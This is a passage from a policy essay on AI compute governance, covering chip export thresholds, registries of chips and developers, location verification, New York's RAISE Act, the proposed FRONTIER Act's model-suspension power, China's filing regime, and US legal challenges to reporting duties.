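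Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An aggregate TPP of 12 million, summed over all the chips, is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent because newer chips are more than twice as fast.

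The table converts the three thresholds into H100s and shows how long that many chips would need for a training run of 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Threshold | Roughly how many H100s | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal on clusters | 10^20 operations a second | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Environmental reporting bill | 50 megawatts | 36,000 | 80 days |
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million aggregate TPP | 750 | 10.5 years |

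The export rule's threshold is low because the rule is meant to limit what Chinese companies can train, and they can train good models with far less than 10^26 operations. By the same arithmetic, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2's in just under four months.

Critics of customer checks worry about surveillance of lawful customers. *Computing Power* treats this as a reasonable concern and cites Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. People now use computers for nearly everything, so records of who computes what could reveal a lot about them. Companies also rent computing power on the understanding that its owner won't look at their trade secrets. In response, the paper proposes checking only direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power, using facts a cloud company already has, such as how many chip-hours a customer bought and how the chips were networked.

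This reply is good when the threshold is a $100 million purchase, but weaker under the November rule. At $2 an hour each, 750 chips cost about $13 million a year to rent, which is still far more than a private person would spend. But a Chinese company could rent through several shell companies that each stay below the threshold, so a careful data centre operator will question its smaller customers too. The threshold may therefore do little to limit who has to answer questions, even though it limits who needs a licence. In October, lawyers on Mondaq (2026) were already urging data centre operators to know who owns and uses the chips they host, and for what purposes.

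Most of this information will stay with the companies. The data centre asks its customers who owns them, and the supplier keeps records of how the data centre checks them. BIS sees the details when someone applies for a licence, claims an exception that requires a report, or has to produce its records. This leaves no central list to steal and keeps most lawful customers out of government files. But officials might not look at a record until they already suspect something, so the records are a poor source of early warning.

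### Export control and domestic reporting

The November rule applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A US developer that trains a model in Texas on its own chips has nothing to report to BIS under the rule, however large the training run. Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report on their own models and clusters, but did not forbid them from building either. It is consistent to support one policy and oppose the other, as the Trump administration has done by revoking the reporting order and issuing the export rule.

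If data centres in Japan and Malaysia manage to identify their customers, US cloud companies can presumably do it too. But that wouldn't show that US officials need to know who the companies' domestic customers are.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on the items, their total processing performance (TPP), the parties and the destination. BIS will therefore find out how much computing power an American cloud company is adding in Malaysia, but not how much it is adding in Virginia. Companies will want to report in this case because it is less of a burden than applying for a licence, as their local competitors must.

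BIS may also be exceeding its legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to regulate a service as well as the export of goods, and that BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

### A registry of chips

A chip registry would record who has each AI chip. In the version *Computing Power* describes, chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip would have a unique identifier. Inspectors could compare these records with the chips installed in data centres. Making unregistered chips in secret would be difficult because hardly anyone can build the factories needed. The government would learn who owns how much computing power, but not who rents it or what they do with it. Malaysia's import disclosures and the monthly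 reports to BIS would each supply part of such a registry.

The paper says that before governments set up an international registry, they should ask what privacy interests the tracking would infringe and how corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the information. It also warns that central control over large amounts of computing power could help governments suppress dissent, or let powerful companies use the state for their own ends. A registry only records chips, but a government could use it to find out whose chips to seize and whose supply to cut off. Spies would want the information too, and the paper warns that even staff who move between the regulator and competing firms could carry secrets.

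Supporters of a registry respond to the privacy concern by arguing that AI chips are a tiny share of all chips. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022. A registry could ignore phones, laptops and games consoles, at least until people learn to train large models on them. Governments also record many other transactions. For example, US businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

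This is a fairly good answer for private individuals, who don't buy data-centre chips. It doesn't address concentrated power, because the few chips in the registry would be the ones that matter most. To limit that power, the paper relies on legal safeguards, such as limits on what regulators may request, court review and public reports on the regulator's work. It also proposes that regulators review the list of controlled chips at least once a year.

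Smuggling is a more practical problem. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes a common method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000. A registry would keep listing those chips in the third country until someone checked in person, and BIS has very few people to do that.

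### Chips that report their location

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports. The bill would also require chip makers to share credible information about chips that might have been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

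The bill doesn't prescribe a method. In one popular option, which needs no satellite positioning, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in five milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away, because light would need nearly 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

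Through location tracking, the government, or the chip maker on its behalf, would learn roughly where each chip is throughout its life, but not what it is computing. Tracking is more intrusive than a registry because it continues after the sale, even if the owner has done nothing suspicious.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking wouldn't be feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or a Chinese intermediary. He is right that location can't distinguish between them, though customer checks might. He also warns that attackers could exploit a tracking system or fool it by routing signals through other computers. The timing method largely prevents this kind of deception, because rerouting adds delay and a computer nearer the server can't sign for the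 chip unless someone has stolen the chip's key.

The concern about attackers is harder to dismiss, because they could target any new channel into a data centre, and the collected locations would be valuable to an enemy. The danger of a channel depends on what it can do. A chip that can only answer a message is much safer than one that a regulator can switch off remotely. *Computing Power* discusses remote shutdown as a speculative idea and warns that malicious actors could use it to disable computing infrastructure.

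Hoefer's last objection is that lawful companies would bear the cost while smugglers found ways around the rules. That is partly true of any rule that relies on honest buyers, but when a chip stops responding to location checks, investigators at least know where to start. He would rather have Congress monitor who acquires advanced chips and how they use them. This might catch more smuggling, but the government would learn more about lawful customers than it would from their chips' locations.

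Nvidia and other chip companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That position is now difficult for Nvidia to maintain. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the company will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The announcement suggests that ordinary customers can tolerate tracking, though it doesn't show that the software would defeat a determined smuggler.

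In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in the annual defence bill, and that the administration had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval it needed have since agreed to keep it in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory. Inventory monitoring might look more like a registry of exported chips.

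### Sales lost abroad

Chip makers have been among the strongest critics of export controls, largely because of lost sales. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Tracking and customer checks could also put off buyers in other countries who don't want the US government to know what they own, or who fear that the rules will change after they have built a data centre.

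Those buyers have few good alternatives now, so many will probably accept the conditions. *Computing Power* predicts a slower effect, in which restrictions give China stronger reasons to develop a supply chain without American companies. If other countries started buying Chinese chips to avoid American checks, American companies would lose sales and US officials would lose information. The objection is much weaker against a domestic rule, because requiring a developer to report a cluster in Texas gives a buyer in Brazil no reason to avoid American chips.

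## Keeping a registry of developers and limiting its use

A registry of developers can be much simpler than a registry of chips, and at its shortest is just a list of company names. Critics still say that it invites overreach, a word that covers several harms. Someone could leak or steal any trade secrets in the registry. Officials could use it to go after companies they dislike, or pass the data to another agency for an unrelated purpose. And if companies may not operate without registering, registration might work like a licence. These harms have different causes, so a registry that is fairly safe from one can still be badly exposed to another.

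### What would have to go wrong

A registry that holds trade secrets could leak them, and governments have lost company filings before. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, and stole unpublished earnings announcements. The Commission later accused a group of traders of making at least $4.1 million from them. Critics can therefore worry about leaks without believing that officials mean any harm. Whether a registry holds anything worth stealing depends on what developers must report. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would include test results and each developer's security measures, which would be useful to an attacker.

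Selective enforcement requires a rule that a disfavoured company may have broken, and officials who are free to choose whom to pursue. A registry makes this easier because a late or inaccurate filing is easy to find. One precedent comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A Treasury inspector general reported in 2013 that IRS staff had singled out applications for tax-exempt status because of names such as "Tea Party", and that some groups had waited more than three years. A second report, in 2017, found that staff had used left-leaning names too. But officials could hurt those groups by doing nothing because the groups needed a decision, whereas a company that only has to file a statement doesn't need one.

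Even without a registry, officials can single out a company, as OpenAI accuses California of doing in its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

Registry data could be put to unrelated uses if officials ignored the limits on it or if the legislature removed them. The second is harder to guard against. The US government promised to keep answers to the 1940 census confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942. The following year, the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living around Washington. AI companies have far less to fear than those people did, but a legislature could remove the legal protection for their data in the same way.

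Registration works as a licence only if the law forbids operating without it and the authority can refuse to grant it. Critics who point only to the prohibition still need to show that the authority can refuse.

### New York's disclosure statement

The RAISE Act's registration duty is a single section of New York's General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Most of what a company must disclose is already public, but the list of owners is sensitive. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or who did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more, and often there will be none. The law therefore reveals most about companies whose investors the public doesn't already know. A company must also renew its statement early if the information changes materially,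 which could happen whenever a new investor reaches 5%.

The section doesn't specify whether the office's published list may include the owners. It expressly excludes only the contact details, so someone could argue that the office may publish the rest.

An unregistered large developer is not allowed to operate a frontier model in New York, but the section gives the office no power to shut one down. The office can impose the penalty of $1,000 a day only after notice and a hearing. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that this penalty is separate from the much larger ones the Attorney General can seek for failures such as not reporting an incident. The Attorney General might also be able to sue under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, a general New York law that allows lawsuits to stop a business from repeatedly acting illegally. Nobody has tested whether a missing disclosure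 statement would count, but a company that refused to file for years would be taking a risk.

The fee, which is each large developer's share of the cost of administering the Act, may matter more than the fine. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the office and the fee come from the revised bill Governor Hochul agreed to in December 2025. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Split equally, that would be about $2 million each for five companies, or about $1 million each for ten.

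For the smallest company in scope, $2 million is about 0.4% of annual revenue, which won't stop it from training models. But the section sets no cap and doesn't specify what the "pro rata" shares are proportional to. The department that sends the bill also enforces the duty, and a company that hasn't paid can't legally operate. So a developer that had filed everything could still break the law by operating before it paid a share it disputed. A cap or a published formula would remove most of this risk.

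The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. A company must set up access, confirm that the person using the portal may act for it, and submit the statement by January 1, 2027. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the office will also receive incident reports through a secure portal. Large developers must send their summaries of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. These summaries and incident reports may describe how unreleased models behave, so they are much more sensitive than the registration statements and would probably be the first thing a thief looked for in the office's systems.

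The state hasn't said much about enforcement. The Paypers reports that the state can act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. A week after the portal opened, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. The state could ease some of the worry about selective enforcement by publishing, before January, how long it will wait for a late filing and what it will do after that.

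The office can also ask for more information. It already decides what the registration statement must contain, and a section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The section specifically mentions sending companies' safety frameworks to the office. Making a framework part of the registration statement would create a different kind of duty, because an official can judge a safety framework inadequate but has little to judge in an address.

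The filings may also be shared beyond the office that collects them. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office may pass the quarterly risk assessments to other government authorities. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing warnings about dangerous models with other safety regulators is related to the reports' original purpose and could make them more useful. But if this needs no new legislation, New York's legislature would have no vote on who else reads the reports, and each additional recipient could leak them.

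### The FRONTIER Act's registry

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, in July 2026. It was revised in November, but the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is useful because it combines a registry with a power to suspend models. It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

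| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Registration; safety framework; annual audit; risk summaries, normally every three months |
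| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an independent organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |

The bill requires a developer to register only if it meets both a spending test and a revenue test. The spending test lets the bill set its revenue threshold at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, far below New York's $500 million. A heavily funded laboratory would therefore have to register soon after it started selling something, but one that had spent $1 billion and had no revenue would not.

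The registration duty closely follows New York's. The statement covers the same names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current one. The differences are mostly in enforcement. Developers would have to renew the statement every year, and the penalty would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The US Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce the part of the bill that contains the registration duty. A court might then order the developer to file, or possibly to stop operating until it did.

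The bill gives officials less discretion than New York's law does over what the statement must contain. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would prescribe the statement's form, but the bill lists the required contents and has no clause letting the office require more. It also has no procedure for refusing a statement, so a company that wants to be on the list can put itself there, as it can under New York's law.

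Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill is meant to displace closely related state laws, including the RAISE Act. If Congress passed it, large developers would probably file one statement with the federal government instead of separate ones in New York and Illinois.

### The power to suspend a model

A separate part of the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

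The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding that states its factual basis.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most | Secretary of Commerce |
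| Hearing on the provisional order | Developer applies within 10 days; decision within 30 days of the application | Secretary of Commerce |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days; renewable for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding | Secretary of Commerce |
| Lawsuit against a final order | Court sets a schedule within 10 days of filing | Federal district court in Washington |
| Appeal | Within 30 days of the judgment | D.C. Circuit |

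The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing, but also decides whether that evidence is adequate. A developer that applied on the first day would have its answer within 30 days. The provisional order would then lapse within a week unless a final order replaced it, so the model could be suspended for about 37 days before a court could review the case. If the developer took all ten days allowed to apply, the suspension could last the full 45 days.

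Courts can review a provisional order only after a final order follows it. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, it seems no court ever considers whether it was justified. A developer could still claim that the law is unconstitutional, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But a developer at the bottom of the very large tier earns about $4.6 million a day, so if one model brought in all of its revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost it over $200 million.

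Court review of a final order is also limited. The test is fairly deferential: the court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend the order. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. An order covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by distilling the model into a new one.

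The bill gives some protection against improvised orders. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and publish the final ones, with redactions. Such orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An accelerationist might reasonably prefer these limits to having an administration claim similar powers under an old law with no deadlines. New York's office has no comparable power, though Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is considering a requirement for emergency shut-off mechanisms.

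The registry adds very little to the power to suspend. A suspension order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer, so they need an address. The order also binds the developer's affiliates, and a list of owners might help identify them. But the evidence of danger would come from incident reports and from the independent assessors, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

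The two powers don't cover the same companies. The Secretary could suspend a model from a frontier developer of any size, but only large developers would register. The registry would therefore list the companies officials could easily find anyway and omit those they might not know about. The emergency power would work almost as well without the registry, and it is the only reason a registered developer would have to fear being listed. Critics worried about overreach should concentrate on the emergency power's 45 days without a court.

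### How filing became approval in China

China's system began as something closer to a notification, since companies could launch a service before filing. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing included the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. The regulator had 30 working days to record a complete filing and publish it.

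In August 2023 new rules extended the filing duty to chatbots and other generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and added a security assessment. Companies began to wait for the regulator's clearance before opening a service to the public, although the filing duty had not formally become a licence. Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but restricted access until August 31, when a first group of companies received clearance. By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 generative AI services.

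The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were testing AI models with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. A Chinese technical standard from the same year calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

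For public chatbots, filing became approval in practice, without the need for a law that openly created licences. Officials only had to require an assessment with the filing that companies needed before launch, and then judge the assessment.

Much of this doesn't carry over to the United States. The Chinese regulator is also a censor, the rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values", and a company has little hope of overturning a refusal in court. New York's statement contains no assessment that an official could reject. It would start to resemble the Chinese filing if the office required it to include a safety framework and treated it as incomplete when the framework was weak.

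Under the proposal by Hadfield and her co-authors, a developer that disclosed too little could lose its registration, which makes the proposal closer to China's system than New York's law or the federal bill are. They wanted a light duty, but how light it stayed would depend on how officials judged the disclosures. A legislature can avoid this by specifying that a statement takes effect when the company submits it, and that officials can respond to a poor one only with a fine or a request for corrections.

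### Which safeguard deals with which harm

Defenders of registries offer several safeguards, and they work against different harms.

| Safeguard | Leaked or stolen secrets | Selective enforcement | Unrelated use | Registration as a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Blocks release on request, but not theft | No help; can hide it | Little help | No help |
| Purpose limit | No help | Little help | Works until a legislature repeals it | No help |
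| Access log | Helps trace a leak | May show whom officials looked up | Helps detect it | No help |
| Expiry date | Helps if officials delete old data | Ends it only when the law lapses | Helps if officials delete old data | Makes legislators vote again |
| Redaction | Hides secrets from the public and competitors | No help | No help if officials hold the full text | No help |
| Names only | Leaves almost nothing to steal | No help | Leaves little to reuse | Leaves nothing to judge |

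New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Companies will report more candidly if competitors and journalists can't request the reports. But the exemption prevents outsiders from checking whether the office treats similar incidents alike. The office will summarise the incident reports in an annual public report, which could help if it also covers how the office responded.

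The FRONTIER Act's confidentiality rules have gaps. Its exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers the independent assessments of very large developers but not incident reports or registration statements. Those would have only that law's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill restricts incident reports and risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but it lets every state's attorney general opt in to receive them, so as many as 50 more offices could hold copies.

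Redaction can make a government database more attractive to a thief. Under the bill, a developer could black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it publishes, but would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. One office would then hold the most sensitive passages from every large developer. The need-to-know rule, as worded, doesn't cover those complete copies, although the department could extend similar protection to them by regulation. It would be safer for officials to inspect the full copy at the company and keep only the redacted one.

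Neither New York's registration section nor the federal bill limits what officials may do with registration data or requires a log of who has looked at it. Such a limit and a log would both be easy to add. A log deters misuse only if someone outside the office, such as an inspector general, reads it. The best protection against a future legislature repealing a limit on use is to have already deleted the data. The requirement to report five years of past owners works against this because it makes the office collect history it may not need.

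An expiry date for the duty itself would make legislators decide whether the registry was worth keeping. The office would have to show what it had done with the filings, which would be useful even if the legislature renewed the law. If the date came too early, though, the law might lapse before officials had enough filings to learn from. Five years would give New York two or three rounds of disclosure statements and about 20 quarterly summaries from each large developer.

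A registry that lists only names protects companies best, but it leaves out most of the information that made a registry attractive. Customers could still see which companies had registered, and adding a confidential emergency contact would make the registry more useful at little risk. New York's registry is already close to this, except that it also collects ownership data. A legislature that wanted that data only to work out which affiliates' revenue counts could ask for it when a company's status was in doubt.

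None of these safeguards prevents selective enforcement, which depends on how much discretion officials have in applying penalties and very little on what the registry contains. The largest developers are already well known. The protections that help are published enforcement criteria, a hearing before a fine, a court that can act quickly, and constitutional limits on what a government may demand. New York's hearing requirement helps a company that officials have treated harshly, but it does nothing when officials choose not to penalize a company.

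The FRONTIER Act might make that kind of favouritism easier. While a federal lawsuit is under way, no state attorney general could sue the same developer for the same violation under that part of the bill, and any existing state case would have to pause. This would protect a developer from fighting many states at once, but it would also let a sympathetic administration sue first, ask for little, and keep the states out while the case lasted.

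## Checking the legal basis

US critics of compute reporting argue that the Defense Production Act gave the Biden administration no authority to create the 2023 reporting duty, and that any reporting duty violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing companies to speak. The argument about authority matters only when a president acts without a new statute. The free-speech argument also applies to statutes, so it is the bigger threat to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

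### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of a factory's other customers, but it also lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from anyone, as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

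When BIS proposed its rule in the Federal Register, it linked each group of questions to defence supplies. Arms makers already use AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needed to know how many companies could build the largest models and whether to stimulate production. Safety test results would show which models were reliable enough for military use, and details of security measures would show which ones an enemy could disable or manipulate. BIS also wanted to know about models' dangerous abilities so it could prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models to develop weapons.

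The first of these links is strong, because industrial surveys are meant to count the companies that can make something. The last is much weaker, because testing whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen provides more information about a threat than about a supply. BIS replied that the results would show where to invest in defences, and the Act's definition of national defence does include homeland security. But the same reasoning would justify questions about almost any dangerous product.

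### Whether the 2023 duty was lawful

Sean Reyes, then the Utah Attorney General, and attorneys general from other states argued that the Act lets a president order the production of military supplies but not supervise the development of a new technology. In a letter quoted by Fox News, they called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for finding out who is developing AI models and putting pressure on them. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI" about the executive order, with witnesses from several free-market groups.

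Courts sometimes reject a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because it considered the department's stated reason contrived. The attorneys general could have pointed out that the executive order's title referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and did not mention defence supplies. But an agency may have more than one reason for acting, and BIS's interest in military uses of AI was real.

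The government's best reply was that BIS regularly surveys important industries, including semiconductor makers, under the same regulations, as the law firm Steptoe (2024) notes. Steptoe also points out that the proposed rule would have let BIS only collect information, not make companies change anything. This only partly answers the claim that the rule amounted to supervision, because Steptoe thought companies might still review their procedures to address concerns they detected in the questions, since their answers could affect later policy.

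The AI survey was also less routine than the surveys BIS usually conducts under the regulations it relied on. BIS says most of its surveys cover topics like employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, and some add "a few non-standard questions". Most of the AI survey's questions would have been non-standard, including those about companies' plans, and companies would have had to answer them every quarter.

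A court would probably have accepted the questions about companies, training plans and clusters, because the statute is broad and the duty was small, costing perhaps 15 companies $50,000 a year each. The questions about dangerous abilities were more likely to be rejected, especially after June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

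No court appears to have decided the matter. The attorneys general did not have to report anything themselves, so they would have struggled to show that the duty harmed them. The companies that received the mandatory survey in January 2024 had a better claim, but none is known to have sued. The repeal then ended the dispute without resolving it, so a later president could try the same approach and face the same objection.

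### When a legislature creates the duty

A new statute would remove this objection, because officials would no longer have to fit AI safety into a law about defence supplies. Congress could specify who must report and what they must report, as the FRONTIER Act would. The objection doesn't apply to the three states, which never relied on the Defense Production Act.

A legislature still has to stay within its own powers. Congress usually relies on its power to regulate interstate commerce, and a company that spends $140 million on computing for a product it sells nationwide is plainly engaged in that commerce. States have broader powers, but they may not discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily, and a16z argues that some AI proposals do this. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise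 pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all that pork comes from other states.

Even if Congress passes a reporting law, courts may block it. In January 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small US companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding money in shell companies, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. Reporting began in 2024. That March a federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to require it, because forming a company is not in itself commerce, and in December a judge in Texas blocked the law nationwide.

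The Supreme Court lifted the Texas order in January 2025, and by late February the Treasury could enforce the Act in most of the country. In March the Treasury, under a new administration, exempted every company formed in the United States, so the Act applied only to foreign companies that register to do business there. A federal appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the Act in December 2025, but by then very few companies had to report.

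The Alabama judge's reasoning would be a weak argument against compute reporting. The ownership law covered companies that might do no business at all, such as one that exists only to hold a family's holiday home, whereas training a frontier model requires buying or renting many chips. The Treasury's retreat is more relevant because it relied on a clause that let the department exempt whole classes of companies. A legislature that wants compute reporting to outlast an administration should therefore keep such clauses narrow, though officials could still decline to enforce the duty.

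### Why "code is speech" misses most of the dispute

The slogan "code is speech" comes from the 1990s, when US export rules restricted encryption software. In 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later another appeals court accepted this but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government was regulating what the program did rather than what it expressed.

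The free speech argument works better against requiring a licence to publish weights than against requiring a report, because a developer that reports its compute can still publish any code or weights it likes. Weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because people don't write them by hand and can't read them as an explanation of anything.

A stronger objection is that a required report is itself speech. The First Amendment also protects the right of people and companies not to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges use when a law requires a company to disclose something.

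| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | Government loses |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary | Could go either way |
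| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | Government wins |

Commercial speech originally meant speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, and judges disagree about what else it covers. They also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk.

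### Forced facts and forced opinions

A government can usually make a food company print how much sugar is in its cereal, but it would have much more trouble making the company print its views on whether sugar is harming public health. Recent Ninth Circuit cases have mostly followed this distinction.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social media company X challenged a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit ruled for X in September 2024. It suggested that California could make a platform disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies, but the law also made companies take positions on controversial topics in categories the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

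The closest parallel to compute reporting is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. These facts about each company mattered to investors, and reporting them did not require it to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

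The same judges found that California probably could not require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the suppliers hold the data, so a company would have to collect it from them or rely on industry averages. The risk assessments required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

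Applied to AI, these rulings suggest the following:

| What a law requires | Closest ruling | Likely result in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in the company's own training | A company's own emissions: allowed | Probably lawful |
| Operations another company used to train the original model | Suppliers' emissions: blocked | Doubtful if the company has to estimate them |
| The company's existing safety framework | Existing moderation policies: probably allowed | Probably lawful |
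| A published assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk assessments: blocked | Uncertain |

A company can calculate its training compute, like its emissions, from its own records. Reporting 3 × 10^26 operations doesn't commit the company to a view on whether that much compute is dangerous. A company might disagree with the counting method, for example over whether to include teacher models, but a legislature could specify the method and let the company state only that its total follows that method.

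The weak point is the connection to commerce. The judges in *Sanchez* relied on investors' interest in emissions, while compute reports are mainly for officials. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that one judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked even the companies' own emissions reports, because he didn't think investors' interest in a fact was enough to make disclosing it commercial speech. His argument would also apply to compute. It could gain support, since the ruling was preliminary and the parties had until November 23 to request a rehearing.

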